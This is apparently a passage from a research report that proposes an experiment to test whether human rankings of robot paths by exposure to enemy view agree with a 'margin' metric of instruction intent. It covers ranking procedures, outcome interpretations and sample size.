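People agreed with the margin less about the worst path than about the best, and researchers still don't know why. An experiment could distinguish between the five explanations by fixing the true distances in advance. Each map would have five paths of the same length, equally clear of obstacles, with 10, 25, 40, 55 and 70 metres in enemy view. The instruction would be to spend as few metres as possible in view.

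If the intent value for stealth is 1, the margins of these paths are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so the two best paths differ by as much as the two worst. The instruction names the quantity that the software measures, so anyone who reverses two paths has made a mistake. The best path has 10 metres in view because people could recognise a path with nothing in view without judging lengths.

The gaps between paths are equal in metres but not in proportion, which was also a problem with the sliding puzzles. The second path has two and a half times as much exposure as the first, while the fifth has only 27 percent more than the fourth. The experimenter could test whether this matters by telling some participants that the robot is a decoy and should stay in view as long as possible. The 70-metre path would then be the best and the 10-metre path the worst on the same map.

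Half of the participants would fill in their ranking from the best path down, and half from the worst path up. Everyone would also compare neighbouring paths in pairs, which avoids end effects. Then they would score each path's exposure against a reference, such as a 40-metre path with a score of 100. The 10-metre path should then score 25, and the 70-metre path 175.

A second part of the experiment would use ordinary instructions, such as "go quickly and stealthily", on maps where the objectives conflict. Before seeing any paths, participants would state their own intent as the longest route and the most exposure they would accept. They would also say how much farther they would travel to avoid a metre of exposure. Software could then rank the paths once using the limits, which treats the intent as a target, and once using the trade-off, which treats it as a set of weights.

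If a participant's ranking differed from the metric's, the experimenter would show them the paths' length and exposure and ask whether they wanted to change their answer. This addresses the circularity, because someone who changes the order probably misjudged the paths at first, while someone who keeps it probably interprets the instruction differently from the way the metric does. A few people may change their answer to please the experimenter, so some participants should see the figures for pairs they ranked in the same order as the metric.

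A week later, everyone would repeat the task on mirror images of the maps, which would make the first answers harder to remember. The main outcomes would have these meanings:

| Outcome | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| People order the top pair and the bottom pair equally well | People judge poor paths as precisely as good ones, so crowding becomes a better explanation of the earlier results |
| People make more mistakes about the worst pair under both the stealth and decoy instructions | People judge a path less precisely the farther it is from the intent |
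| People confuse the 55- and 70-metre paths under both instructions | Long stretches are hard to compare, whatever the intent |
| The errors move to the top when people start from the worst path | People become less careful as they fill in a ranking |
| The order is right but the scores are badly spaced | People can validate a ranker but not a gauge |
| People agree with the metric much more when it uses their own intent | They had read the instruction differently from the researchers |
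| People keep an order that conflicts with the metric after seeing the figures, and repeat it a week later | The metric doesn't represent their intent |
| People change their order unpredictably after a week | Their rankings were partly guesses, and the reliability limit applies |

People might both judge poor paths less precisely and read "stealthily" in different ways. The two parts of the experiment would give a separate estimate of each effect.

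The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose 90 percent of people order the top pair correctly and 80 percent order the bottom pair correctly. About 200 independent judgements of each pair would give a researcher an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Shaikh and Goodrich collected 423 rankings from 47 people, which would probably be enough here too, although answers from the same person aren't fully independent.

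Testing the margin as an alarm would require moving enemies. Participants would watch a robot follow a path as its exposure rose or fell, and press a button when they wanted it to stop and ask. On some maps the enemies would retreat, making the path stealthier than the instruction required. If people left the robot alone on those maps while cosine similarity triggered an alarm, that would be the first human evidence for the advantage the margin was designed to have. The experimenter could use half of each person's maps to set that person's limit, then count the missed and needless stops on the other half.
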